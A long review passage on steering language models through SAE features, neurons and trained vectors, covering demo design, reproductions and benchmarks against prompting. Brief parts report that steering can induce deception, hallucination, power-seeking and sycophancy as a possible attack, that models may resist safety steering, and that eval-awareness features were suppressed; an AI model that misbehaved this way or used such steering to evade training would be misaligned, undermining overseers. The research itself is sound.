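Three recent studies test whether descriptions of AI have similar effects. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary mouse and a standard pointing task. For two of the three rounds, they said AI was assisting the mouse, in one case using signals from the student's body. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but speed, accuracy, workload and usability did not differ significantly. In interviews, students still described the mouse with supposed predictive AI as "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected deception even when asked. Much of the surviving evidence from a public demo is spontaneous praise of this kind.

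Expectations also affected how people rated language models after using them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models and to a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. Before starting, people given an overstated description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those given an understated one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used. The description had no significant effect on quality, and quality did not predict how people's impressions changed. An AI judge scored the work and agreed only modestly with human raters, who agreed no better with one another.

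In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) let 365 people choose between two models that were secretly the same. When the page included energy ratings, 39 percent chose the efficient model with the lower performance rating. These participants then reported lower satisfaction and quality than those who chose the other model. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but participants chose their own model, so those who picked the efficient one may have been harder to please for other reasons. Morabito and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they assigned participants at random.

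These experiments suggest caution in interpreting reactions to steering demos, though none of them involved steering. Anthropic told visitors in a notice not to expect reasonable responses from Golden Gate Claude, which may have made its coherent moments more impressive. Goodfire promoted steering as precise control, which could have led users to attribute chance changes to a slider. Both effects are less likely to distort measures of the finished work than ratings.

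### A demo designed to produce evidence

An operator could turn a public steering page into an experiment with few changes. The site would log the full sessions of visitors who agreed to take part, including abandoned attempts, and randomly assign each visitor a method for completing the same task. For example, the task might be to get the model to explain the Andromeda Galaxy to a ten-year-old in under 100 words while keeping five listed facts. Raters who did not know which method each visitor used would score the results and count the facts separately, so that an appealing but false answer could not rank first.

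| Visitor's control | What it does | What comparing it with the real slider would test |
|---|---|---|
| Real slider | Steers along the labelled feature | – |
| Random slider | Steers along a random direction with the same label and strength | Whether the chosen direction matters |
| Dummy slider | Leaves the activations alone | Whether steering helps at all |
| Text box | Adds a written instruction | Whether steering beats prompting |

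With a fixed seed, the dummy would return the same reply every time, and visitors would soon notice. The site would therefore have to use a new seed in every group whenever a visitor asked for another reply. The dummy's replies would then vary by chance, which would show how much of the feeling of control comes from seeing the text change.

Random directions are not a neutral baseline either. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), language-specific vectors scored 65.87 on a multilingual mathematics test, while random vectors of equal length scored 62.43. The demo should use several random directions, in case one happens to help or do unusual damage. As a further control, Raj chose comparison directions that disturbed the model's unrelated predictions as much as the real ones did, and the real ones still had clearly stronger effects on the target behaviour. The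 operator should also choose the layer and the slider's range using separate prompts before the demo opens.

To test whether visitors can predict the slider's effect, the site could ask them, before they move it, to choose which of several descriptions the next reply will fit. It should ask only a random half of them, because Hsu and colleagues warn that asking about expectations can strengthen the effect of those expectations. The main analysis should include everyone in each group, even people who never touched their slider, because leaving them out would bring back self-selection.

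A public demo is a good way to recruit enough people for a randomized comparison. An operator would need about 385 people per group, or roughly 1,540 across four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 60 percent in the share of visitors who complete the task. Random assignment would make the groups comparable, but they would not represent people who would never visit such a site.

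The dummy and random sliders involve some deception. Morabito and colleagues told their participants about the false descriptions after the session. A demo could also say on its consent page that some controls may not work as labelled. This might lower expectations, but equally in every group.

The same logs could make a public red-teaming challenge informative. If the site randomly assigned visitors to attack either a capped or an uncapped model and recorded every attempt, the operator could report how many people succeeded against each model and how many tries they needed.

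## Attempts to reproduce the demos and measure the result

Since 2025, several researchers have rebuilt a public steering demo, or used the tools behind one, and recorded what the steered model wrote. Most scored the replies to a fixed set of prompts, usually with another language model as judge. Dull and broken replies count as much as striking ones, which avoids the selection effect in transcripts that users choose to share. The scores can't show how visitors experience steering.

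### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Louapre, who works at Hugging Face and lives in Paris, chose the Eiffel Tower as the concept to steer the model toward.

Louapre searched Neuronpedia and found features for the tower in every layer that had an SAE, from layer 3 to layer 27 of the model's 32. He picked layer 15 because Anthropic had steered Claude at a middle layer, where researchers generally expect features to represent abstract concepts. Only one feature in that layer, number 21576, clearly referred to the tower. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

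Louapre first tried the feature on Neuronpedia's steering page and found that the right strength depended on the question. At a strength of 8, Llama answered "Who are you?" as a large metal structure, but at 11 it wrote repetitive gibberish. When Louapre asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the answer clearly mentioned the tower. Anthropic's settings, which Louapre took to be five to ten times a feature's maximum, would have been about 25 to 50 here, but almost anything above 20 produced gibberish.

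To find the best compromise, Louapre had the open model GPT-OSS score each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). Louapre combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, following AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods by Wu and Arora (2025):

H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero. A fluent reply that never mentions the tower therefore does no better than gibberish.

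Louapre tested steering strengths from 0 to about 14 on 50 prompts. Below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often, but its fluency and ability to follow instructions dropped abruptly. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, about half the usual length of the activation vector at that layer. The best scores came from a very narrow range, and even within it some prompts worked well while others failed completely.

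Louapre then tested this setting on 400 prompts and compared it with an unsteered Llama whose system prompt told it to include a recognisable reference to the tower in every reply. The prompted model's harmonic mean score averaged 1.67, and the steered model's averaged 0.44. Because the lowest possible score above zero is 1, the steered model's average means that at least 56 percent of its replies got a zero on some criterion. The prompted model's average means that at least 83 percent of its replies had no zeros.

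The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. A reply with those three scores would have a harmonic mean of about 1, but the actual average harmonic mean was less than half of that because the model often did well on one criterion while failing another. A visitor who saw only the replies that did well on all three would have had a much better impression of the model.

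Clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 to it produced more mentions of the tower without making the replies less fluent. Wu and Arora had found the opposite with Gemma models, and Louapre could not say whether the model or the concept accounted for the difference. Other features may counteract the added value, and clamping may overcome them. Making the model's word choices less random and penalising repeated tokens improved fluency, though the penalty only reduces repetition and does not change what the steering does to the model's activations.

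Louapre also tested whether steering several features at once would work better than steering one. Louapre chose eight of 19 candidates, in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23, and used an automated search to set their strengths jointly. Steering with two or all eight improved the overall score only marginally, as fluency rose a little and mentions of the tower fell slightly. The features may have been redundant, since those Louapre compared in layers 15 and 19 shared several of the passages that activated them most strongly. Alternatively, the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were so noisy.

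The plain prompt won easily, but Louapre thought the prompted model mentioned the tower as if ticking a box. The three criteria don't measure the impression of a character with an obsession, which people had enjoyed in Golden Gate Claude. A prompt asking Llama to play such a character would have matched the demo more closely than one requiring a reference to the tower in every reply.

### Auto Steer against a short instruction

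Louapre needed hundreds of scored replies to tune one feature. Goodfire's Auto Steer was meant to automate this work for developers. Given a request such as "be funny", it generated examples with and without the behaviour, found features that distinguished them and optimised the strength of each. In January 2025, weeks after Goodfire launched the tool, an independent researcher compared it with adding the same request to the prompt.

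The test ran Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B under five conditions. It covered ten requests, including "be professional", "be creative" and "be technical", with 30 prompts for each. Twenty of the 30 were on general subjects, such as how a computer works or how to handle rejection. Of the other ten, five suited the requested behaviour and five made it harder.

| Condition | What changed |
|---|---|
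| Control | Nothing |
| Prompting | The request was at the end of the prompt |
| Auto Steer | Auto Steer chose the features and strengths |
| Assisted search | Llama 3.3 70B chose three of the ten features that best matched the request, and their strengths |
| Prompting and Auto Steer | Both changes together |

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for coherence and for behaviour. A behaviour score of 3 meant no change, and lower scores meant the opposite of the requested behaviour.

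Every method moved behaviour in the right direction. Prompting matched or beat both kinds of steering on most requests and kept coherence at its normal level. Auto Steer alone changed behaviour less than prompting did and lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Combining Auto Steer with prompting changed behaviour the most, with a gain of about 0.4 points, but also lowered coherence. The combination worked particularly well for humour and imagination.

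Steering therefore seems to have added to the effect of a very short instruction. A longer or more forceful instruction might have added as much without the loss of coherence, but the test did not include one.

When Auto Steer was used to make the model more creative, one incoherent reply, a story about a magical forest, kept repeating words such as "ideas" and "creative". This may have happened because features that match the request "be creative" represent talk about creativity rather than imaginative writing. Strengthening them would then change the story's subject but not its style.

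With the 70B model, the assisted search beat Auto Steer on both measures, so at least part of the problem was how Auto Steer chose features and strengths. The researcher described the project as a week's work and the numbers as directional. The ten requests were chosen arbitrarily, and Goodfire updated its software after the test. Goodfire has since withdrawn the API, so nobody can repeat the comparison on the original service.

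### Anthropic's examples on an open model

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) re-examined the claims in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that SAEs produce features people can interpret and that those features can steer a model. They used Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They worked through individual examples instead of scoring a representative sample, arguing that even a few easily found failures matter if the method is meant for safety.

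The attempts reproduced the demos' basic effects. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from those unrelated to coffee to those plainly about it. Turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Steering also worked with more abstract features. A feature for regret and mourning made the model write sadly about summer, and one for lists turned a description of photosynthesis into a labelled list.

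Other features behaved in ways their labels did not predict, and some results depended heavily on the strength.

| Feature label | Strength | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | 2 | Coffee | Coffee |
| Tennis and related terms | 1 | Tennis | Soccer, then basketball |
| Tennis and related terms | 2 | Tennis | Tennis, then other sports |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | Coffee | Coffee |
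| Effects of coffee on health | 6 | Coffee | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | Pigeons | The American robin |
| References to coffee | −20 | Less about coffee | "Casket" in place of "coffin" |

The last row explains the paper's title. The feature was active on the letters "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffin", so its label named a concept although the feature responded to a string of letters. A "Morocco" feature similarly responded to "morsel" and "morals". Suppressing another feature, whose label described exposure to hazards, also removed the word "exposure" from advice on photography. The label was too narrow, and a developer who suppressed the feature to make a chatbot less alarming would also have affected answers about cameras.

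Similar labels were little help in choosing between features. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee, including three in different layers with the same label. Those three activated on different words and had different effects when steered. For five coffee features in layer 18, the team wrote ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. The intended feature was the most active in only two of the five groups of terms.

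Whether a feature activated also depended on context. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little effect in late ones. A strength that worked for one feature could be far too weak for another, since some had no noticeable effect below 10.

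These examples show that misleading labels are easy to find, but not how common they are. Some of the surprises may be weaker than they look. Ronge and colleagues generated 70 tokens per reply with a fixed random seed, so each result is a single sample. If baseball and soccer were about equally likely, a weak push towards tennis might change which one appeared, even if the feature had no connection to soccer. Repeating the prompt with 50 seeds would show whether soccer became more likely or just came up once. The coffin result is more convincing because the feature's activations and its effect when steered both point to the same letters.

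The team's steering may also have differed from Anthropic's. They call it clamping, but they describe it in one place as multiplying the feature's existing activation and in the list of settings as multiplying its vector by the chosen strength. Of these two methods, only adding the scaled vector could introduce coffee where the feature was inactive.

### A larger model that interrupts itself

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used Goodfire's released sparse autoencoders to steer Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Google's to steer three Gemma 2 models. They asked the models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while turning up an unrelated feature. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

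While steered, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped mid-reply, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer. In one reply about probability, it began by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the mathematics. The second attempt scored 75, although it still included an irrelevant law of optics. Successful corrections occurred in 3.8 percent of 4,877 replies, compared with less than 1 percent for each of the smaller models. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 replies.

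The larger model was probably reacting mostly to its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, more often than the steered model did. This fits the most likely explanation for Golden Gate Claude's admissions, which also came after it had mentioned the bridge. However, reading its own text did not fully explain how Llama stayed on topic after a correction. Giving the steered model an equally long on-topic passage to continue accounted for only about half of the improvement.

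Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the rate of successful corrections from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. A prompt can therefore partly counteract steering in this model, which was not apparent when a user told Golden Gate Claude not to mention the bridge. McKenzie and colleagues point out that such resistance could protect a model against hostile steering but could also undo steering meant to make it safer.

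### Why an 8B model might fail where Claude succeeded

Golden Gate Claude may not have succeeded by the standard Louapre used. Anthropic's announcement gave no scores for the demo, and Willison's pretzel recipe would have scored badly on following instructions. The Eiffel Tower Llama's best replies might have looked as good in screenshots. Still, there is a difference to explain, because Anthropic reported coherent output at ten times a feature's maximum, while Llama's output became incoherent at little more than twice its feature's maximum.

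Part of the difference may come from the unit. Ten times 4.77 is about three times the length of Llama's activation vector at layer 15, so gibberish is unsurprising. Ten times the bridge feature's maximum could have steered Claude less strongly if that maximum was smaller relative to Claude's activation vector. Outsiders can't check this because Claude's activations are not public.

Differences between SAEs also make other comparisons unreliable. According to *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), every feature direction in Google's Gemma Scope has a length of 1, while those sampled from a version of Llama Scope range from 0.87 to 2.14. The same steering strength can push the model's activations more than twice as far along one Llama Scope feature as along another. This may help explain why Ronge and colleagues needed such different strengths for different features.

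When McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each feature, Llama 3.3 70B tried to restart in 7.4 percent of replies. With one strength for all features, the rate never exceeded 2.7 percent, because the same strength reduced some replies to gibberish and barely affected others. The researchers also got better results by steering at layer 33, although Goodfire had trained the SAE on layer 50.

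In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) set the steering strength from the average size of a model's active features, which achieved at least 93 percent of the gain from an exhaustive search. They measured whether the text was on topic, which is easier to achieve than usable text. In GPT-2, their method raised the share of replies that a classifier recognised as financial from 7 to 100 percent, but one example was little more than a string of dollar amounts.

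#### Model size

Larger models might tolerate stronger steering. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* reports that steered replies broke down more often in Gemma 3 27B than in a 70B Llama with Goodfire's SAE, and attributes the difference to size. But the two models also had different developers and different SAEs. Size also can't be the only factor, because within Gemma, suppressing features for an intention to murder caused many breakdowns, while suppressing features for suspicion of being tested caused none.

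Comparisons within one family of models are more informative. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of concepts that could be steered in the Pythia models rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no gain after 2.8 billion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* describes a similar trend in Qwen3 models, but that trend disappeared once the researchers corrected how they set the steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether Llama 3.3 70B resisted steering because of its size, its design or its training.

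Fluent steering is possible in a model as small as Louapre's. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that steers groups of connected SAE features across several layers. As steering strength increased on Qwen3.5-27B, a measure of toxic output fell from 0.451 to 0.212 while fluency stayed close to normal, and the same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Reducing toxicity is a different task from inserting a landmark into every reply, but the result counts against the idea that 8 billion parameters are too few. The researchers did not test a 70B model because no public set of SAEs covered enough of its layers.

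Size doesn't remove the trade-off either. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that in models from a few million to several billion parameters, the probability of words related to the concept rose with steering strength and then fell. General performance was best without steering. None of these experiments included a model known to be as large as Claude 3 Sonnet, so this explanation has been only partly tested.

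#### SAE quality

Anthropic's largest SAE had about a thousand times as many features as each SAE that Ronge and colleagues used. More features don't necessarily make steering easier, because a larger SAE tends to split a concept across several features. Anthropic found one feature for San Francisco in its smallest SAE and eleven in its largest. Goodfire had also found that SAEs with fewer features steered better.

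Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better at steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three small models and scored each on how accurately a judge could predict its activations from its labels and on how well its features steered. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, which means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering roughly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The link was strongest for SAEs with few features active at once. All 90 had about 16,000 features, so the study can't show whether an SAE on Anthropic's scale would have improved the Eiffel Tower Llama.

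#### Choice of feature

Anthropic could choose the bridge feature from millions and showed the public one that worked, while Louapre had one clear candidate at the chosen layer. Researchers have tested this explanation more directly than the others, and it has the strongest support.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to words in the input from features that make words more likely in the output. They found that few features do both. To identify the second kind, they first listed the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours. They then turned the feature up while the model continued the neutral words "In my experience," and compared the result with an unsteered run. For each run they calculated:

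P = (1 − r/V) · p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all possible tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. The feature's output score is P with steering minus P without it. On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07.

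Louapre chose the Eiffel Tower feature by the passages that activated it. Neuronpedia's list of tokens the feature makes more likely includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", but nothing obviously connected with the tower. The feature did make Llama mention the tower, so the list doesn't show all of its effects. Still, judging by the list, Louapre may have picked a feature that is better at recognising the tower than at making the model mention it. Anyone who searches Neuronpedia by label runs the same risk.

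Other experiments also show that feature selection matters, but they point to different ways of doing it. Wang and colleagues turned up each feature, measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed, and selected features on that basis. Steering scores averaged about 53 percent higher than with Arad and colleagues' method. Among the features selected this way, interpretability no longer predicted how well a feature steered the model.

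*Steering LLMs?* matched features to tags from online forum posts, then set a separate strength for each feature. On several subjects, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as a light form of fine-tuning. Adding Arad and colleagues' output score helped only modestly. Prompting still worked better, and the paper describes feature steering as a kind of "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than in a product.

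## Tests of steering against prompting and for side effects

In October 2024, five months after releasing Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, a test of whether turning features up and down changes a model reliably, and what else it changes. It covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind the demo, all related to social bias or political ideology. The researchers ran every test on every feature, so they could see how a feature affected subjects its label didn't mention. Someone chatting with a steered model would rarely think to check this.

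### Side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Two of the tests measured general ability: MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many fields, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Accuracy held up at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that, sometimes until the model was unusable. The researchers were surprised that this range was the same for all 29 features. Anthropic refers readers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the method, so the strengths are probably multiples of a feature's normal maximum, as they are in that paper. If so, Claude identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge at a strength of 10, twice the upper end of the range.

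Within the range, some features lowered bias scores on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that measures nine forms of social bias. Turning up a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent, the age score by 17 percent and the disability score by 7 percent, without making the answers less accurate. A neutrality feature reduced bias in all nine categories but may have made the answers slightly less accurate.

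Other labels were poor guides to the effects of steering. Moving "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 percent, though someone might well turn it up hoping for a fairer model. It also raised the age bias score by 13 percent, although the feature isn't necessarily active when the text is about age. The label correctly described the passages that activate the feature but didn't help predict which way steering would shift the model's answers.

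Steering had larger effects on the political questions. The table shows how the shares of anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers changed, in percentage points, as the researchers turned each feature up within the safe range. A dash means Anthropic's summary gives no figure.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
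| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | About −25, to near zero |
| Political neutrality | +18, from 32 to 50 percent | +24 |
| Discrimination awareness | – | −25 |
| The feature specific to immigration | – | A change of 3.9 |

Most of the results in the first column fit the features' labels. In the second, the abortion feature caused a shift of more than 20 points, over five times the effect of the immigration feature. A developer who steered Claude on abortion and tested it only on abortion would have missed this shift. Anthropic suggests that the two concepts may be correlated inside the model, as they are in people's politics.

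The researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers, which left visible noise even near a steering strength of zero. Multiple-choice questions are also a narrow test of a chatbot. The researchers steered the model while it read the question, so some effects may come from a change in how it read the question rather than a change in its opinion. Prompting can also have side effects. In a small preliminary comparison, prompts written to shift Claude's political answers had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of feature steering. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

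### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) made a much larger comparison with prompting, testing a dozen ways of getting a model to bring a given concept into its replies. The team used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts were Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features at those layers. For each concept, the team drew ten ordinary instructions from a public dataset and generated replies of up to 128 tokens. Methods that learn from examples got 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without. SAE steering used the feature that carried the label. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the team put it before the request.

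For every steering method, the team also tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. A language model rates responses on concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the harmonic mean of the three ratings gives an overall score from 0 to 2. Louapre borrowed this scoring for the Eiffel Tower Llama.

| Method | How it works | Average score | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
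|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.894 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights | 0.676, on the 2B model only | – |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained to detect the concept and steer towards it | 0.543 | 0.630 |
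| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without | 0.239 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | The feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe | A direction trained only to detect the concept | 0.098 | 0.108 |

Every reply without a zero scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83 percent of the SAE-steered replies scored zero on some criterion. With prompting on the larger model, at least 53 percent of replies had no zeros. Prompting was also far from perfect, averaging only about 0.7 on the 2B model.

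Prompting worked much better on the larger model, while SAE steering performed about the same. This makes sense because developers train models to follow instructions, which larger models generally do better, but nobody trains models to work well when their activations are altered from outside. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that better models alone will close the gap.

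The benchmark also shows that detecting a concept well has little to do with producing it. When the team used the training examples to choose the SAE feature that best recognised each concept, the average AUROC for detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering.

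The benchmark may underestimate what SAE directions can do. SAE steering depends on the label describing the feature correctly, while a prompt needs only the label's words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic labels often pick out particular tokens and miss broader ideas. On the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on its base version, because none existed for the chat version. The benchmark is still a good test of what visitors to Neuronpedia do, because they also start from a label and trust it. If anything, it overestimates the results they would get, since few visitors would try 14 strengths on several prompts before judging a slider.

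### How much better selection and training helped

Most replies to AxBench defended SAEs by choosing features differently. Arad and colleagues kept only features that make the expected words more likely, and their examples show why that matters. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary", but turning it up far enough made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A later feature for hair scored zero for recognising the word in text, yet steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features in the first half of the model mostly recognised input, and those in the last third mostly influenced output.

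They report a two- to threefold improvement, which is about right when measured from AxBench's published SAE scores. But their own features beat those scores even before filtering, so something else in their set-up must have helped. Compared with those unfiltered features, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. Filtering also discards concepts, whereas a prompt can attempt any concept, including those for which the SAE has no usable feature. In a sample of features from all layers, even a threshold ten times looser than the one that gave the best result removed about 60 percent.

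*Steering LLMs?* labelled features with the tags that people had given their forum posts. With these labels, steered replies included the concept almost as well as prompted ones did. Their overall score was still lower, so most of the difference must come from how well they followed the instruction and how fluently they were written. Better labels had largely solved finding the right feature, but steering with it still made the rest of the reply worse. This result applies to well-matched features, because the method kept only the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum.

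The paper also reports that AxBench's judge, a language model, sometimes gave a concept score of zero to replies that were on the topic or very close to it. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates tended to rate some aspects more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

Steering with several related features may work better than steering with the single best one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the common practice of ranking features by how closely their activations track a behaviour and steering with the top few. Across several methods and tasks, the highest-ranked features were not the most effective set. SAEs often split a concept among many features, as Ronge and colleagues found with coffee, and some of those outside the top few can steer about as well as those in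 it.

Researchers can also train a direction instead of using a ready-made feature, adjusting it until the model becomes more likely to write the desired replies. ReFT-r1, which works this way, scored more than three times as high as SAE steering in AxBench. But a simpler trained vector came last, at 0.026, so the details of the training matter a great deal. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that trained vectors now steer better than averaged ones and preserve more of the output's quality. Trained vectors need examples of the wanted behaviour, so a website can't offer them for every concept a visitor might type.

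Hewitt's experiments challenge the assumption behind sliders that pushing further along a direction gives more of the same thing. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing in a negative tone, at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third one. Hewitt deliberately trained the vectors to do this, so they don't show that ordinary features behave this way. They do show that the assumption can fail, and that users can't assume that combining two well-tested sliders will combine their effects.

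On AxBench's larger model, the gap between steering and prompting has therefore narrowed but not closed. The best SAE results come close to LoRA, which scores little more than half as much as prompting. All of these tests measure whether a method can make a concept appear in a cooperative setting. They don't test whether steered or prompted behaviour persists better when a user tries to stop it. Golden Gate Claude's behaviour had been very persistent in that situation.

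### Which kinds of behaviour respond

Most of AxBench's concepts are topics to write about. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared 50 behaviours of five kinds, from typing double spaces to impersonating Marie Curie. In that study, the distance between positive and negative activations did not predict how well a vector steered.

For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts meant to bring it out and five meant to bring out its opposite or a neutral reply. They paired each prompt with 20 questions, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15 as the steering vector. GPT-4.1 then scored replies from 0 to 100 for the intended trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

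As the strength rose from 1 to 20, the trait became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate setting, and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths. There was no safe range like the one Anthropic had found. The kind of test may be one reason, since a model can still pick the right letter in a multiple-choice exam when its prose has started to deteriorate.

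| Kind of behaviour | Steering | The same Llama, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Albert Einstein | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The scores in the table measure only the trait. Results for style varied widely. Steering handled double spacing well but often did worse than a prompt at capital letters. Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A general shift in activations can make a model more agreeable, but to write as Marie Curie it has to recall facts about her life and combine them with a manner of speaking, and one vector can't supply all that.

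The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. When Bas and Novak compared the peaks of the strength curves, stock characters and style scored highest and personality traits lower, which is nearly the reverse of the order above. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both rankings. The trait scores also don't measure relevance or coherence. Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted ones averaged around 80 and 88. Much of the success with personality traits probably came from replies that expressed the trait but didn't properly address the question.

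Steering had its largest advantage over prompting in producing behaviors developers would least want. It raised scores for hallucination, the invention of facts, more than 60 points above those from prompting, and it also did well at inducing power-seeking and sycophancy. A model trained to be accurate may not follow a prompt to make things up, but steering bypasses that training. Bas and Novak treat this as a possible means of attack.

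A change in what a model writes about itself may not carry over to what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering at the same strength to four open models as the models either answered a questionnaire about risk or performed a risk-taking task. They compared nine ways of computing the vector and found that largely separate directions changed the questionnaire answers and the behavior on the task. A demo user who turned up "caution" and asked the model whether it was cautious could therefore be told yes even if the model still took as many risks as before.

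### Steering with single neurons

SAEs and trained vectors require work before anyone can steer with them. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that open models already contain directions usable for steering in their neurons. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. A researcher can steer by adding that vector directly, even if the text would not have activated the neuron.

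Shone and Dunlap report that these vectors steer about as well as trained methods if the neuron is chosen carefully. To choose it, they looked at the passages that activate each neuron most, automatic descriptions of the neuron, and the words that the Jacobian lens associates with its output. They then picked candidates with a simple similarity search or had a Claude agent pick them. The comparison was with other steering methods, so it doesn't show that the vectors work as well as prompting.

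The choice of neuron may also explain why clamping single neurons failed in the study that tested directions for Paris and Tokyo. That team chose each neuron by what activates it, while *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also considers what a neuron adds to the output. The paper describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An existing description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron adds "John" only when its activation is negative, so turning it up would push the model the wrong way.

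A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to change one concept without affecting others, but the result applies to neurons at their natural strength. The model also normally uses many neurons together. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, it took about 100 neurons to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

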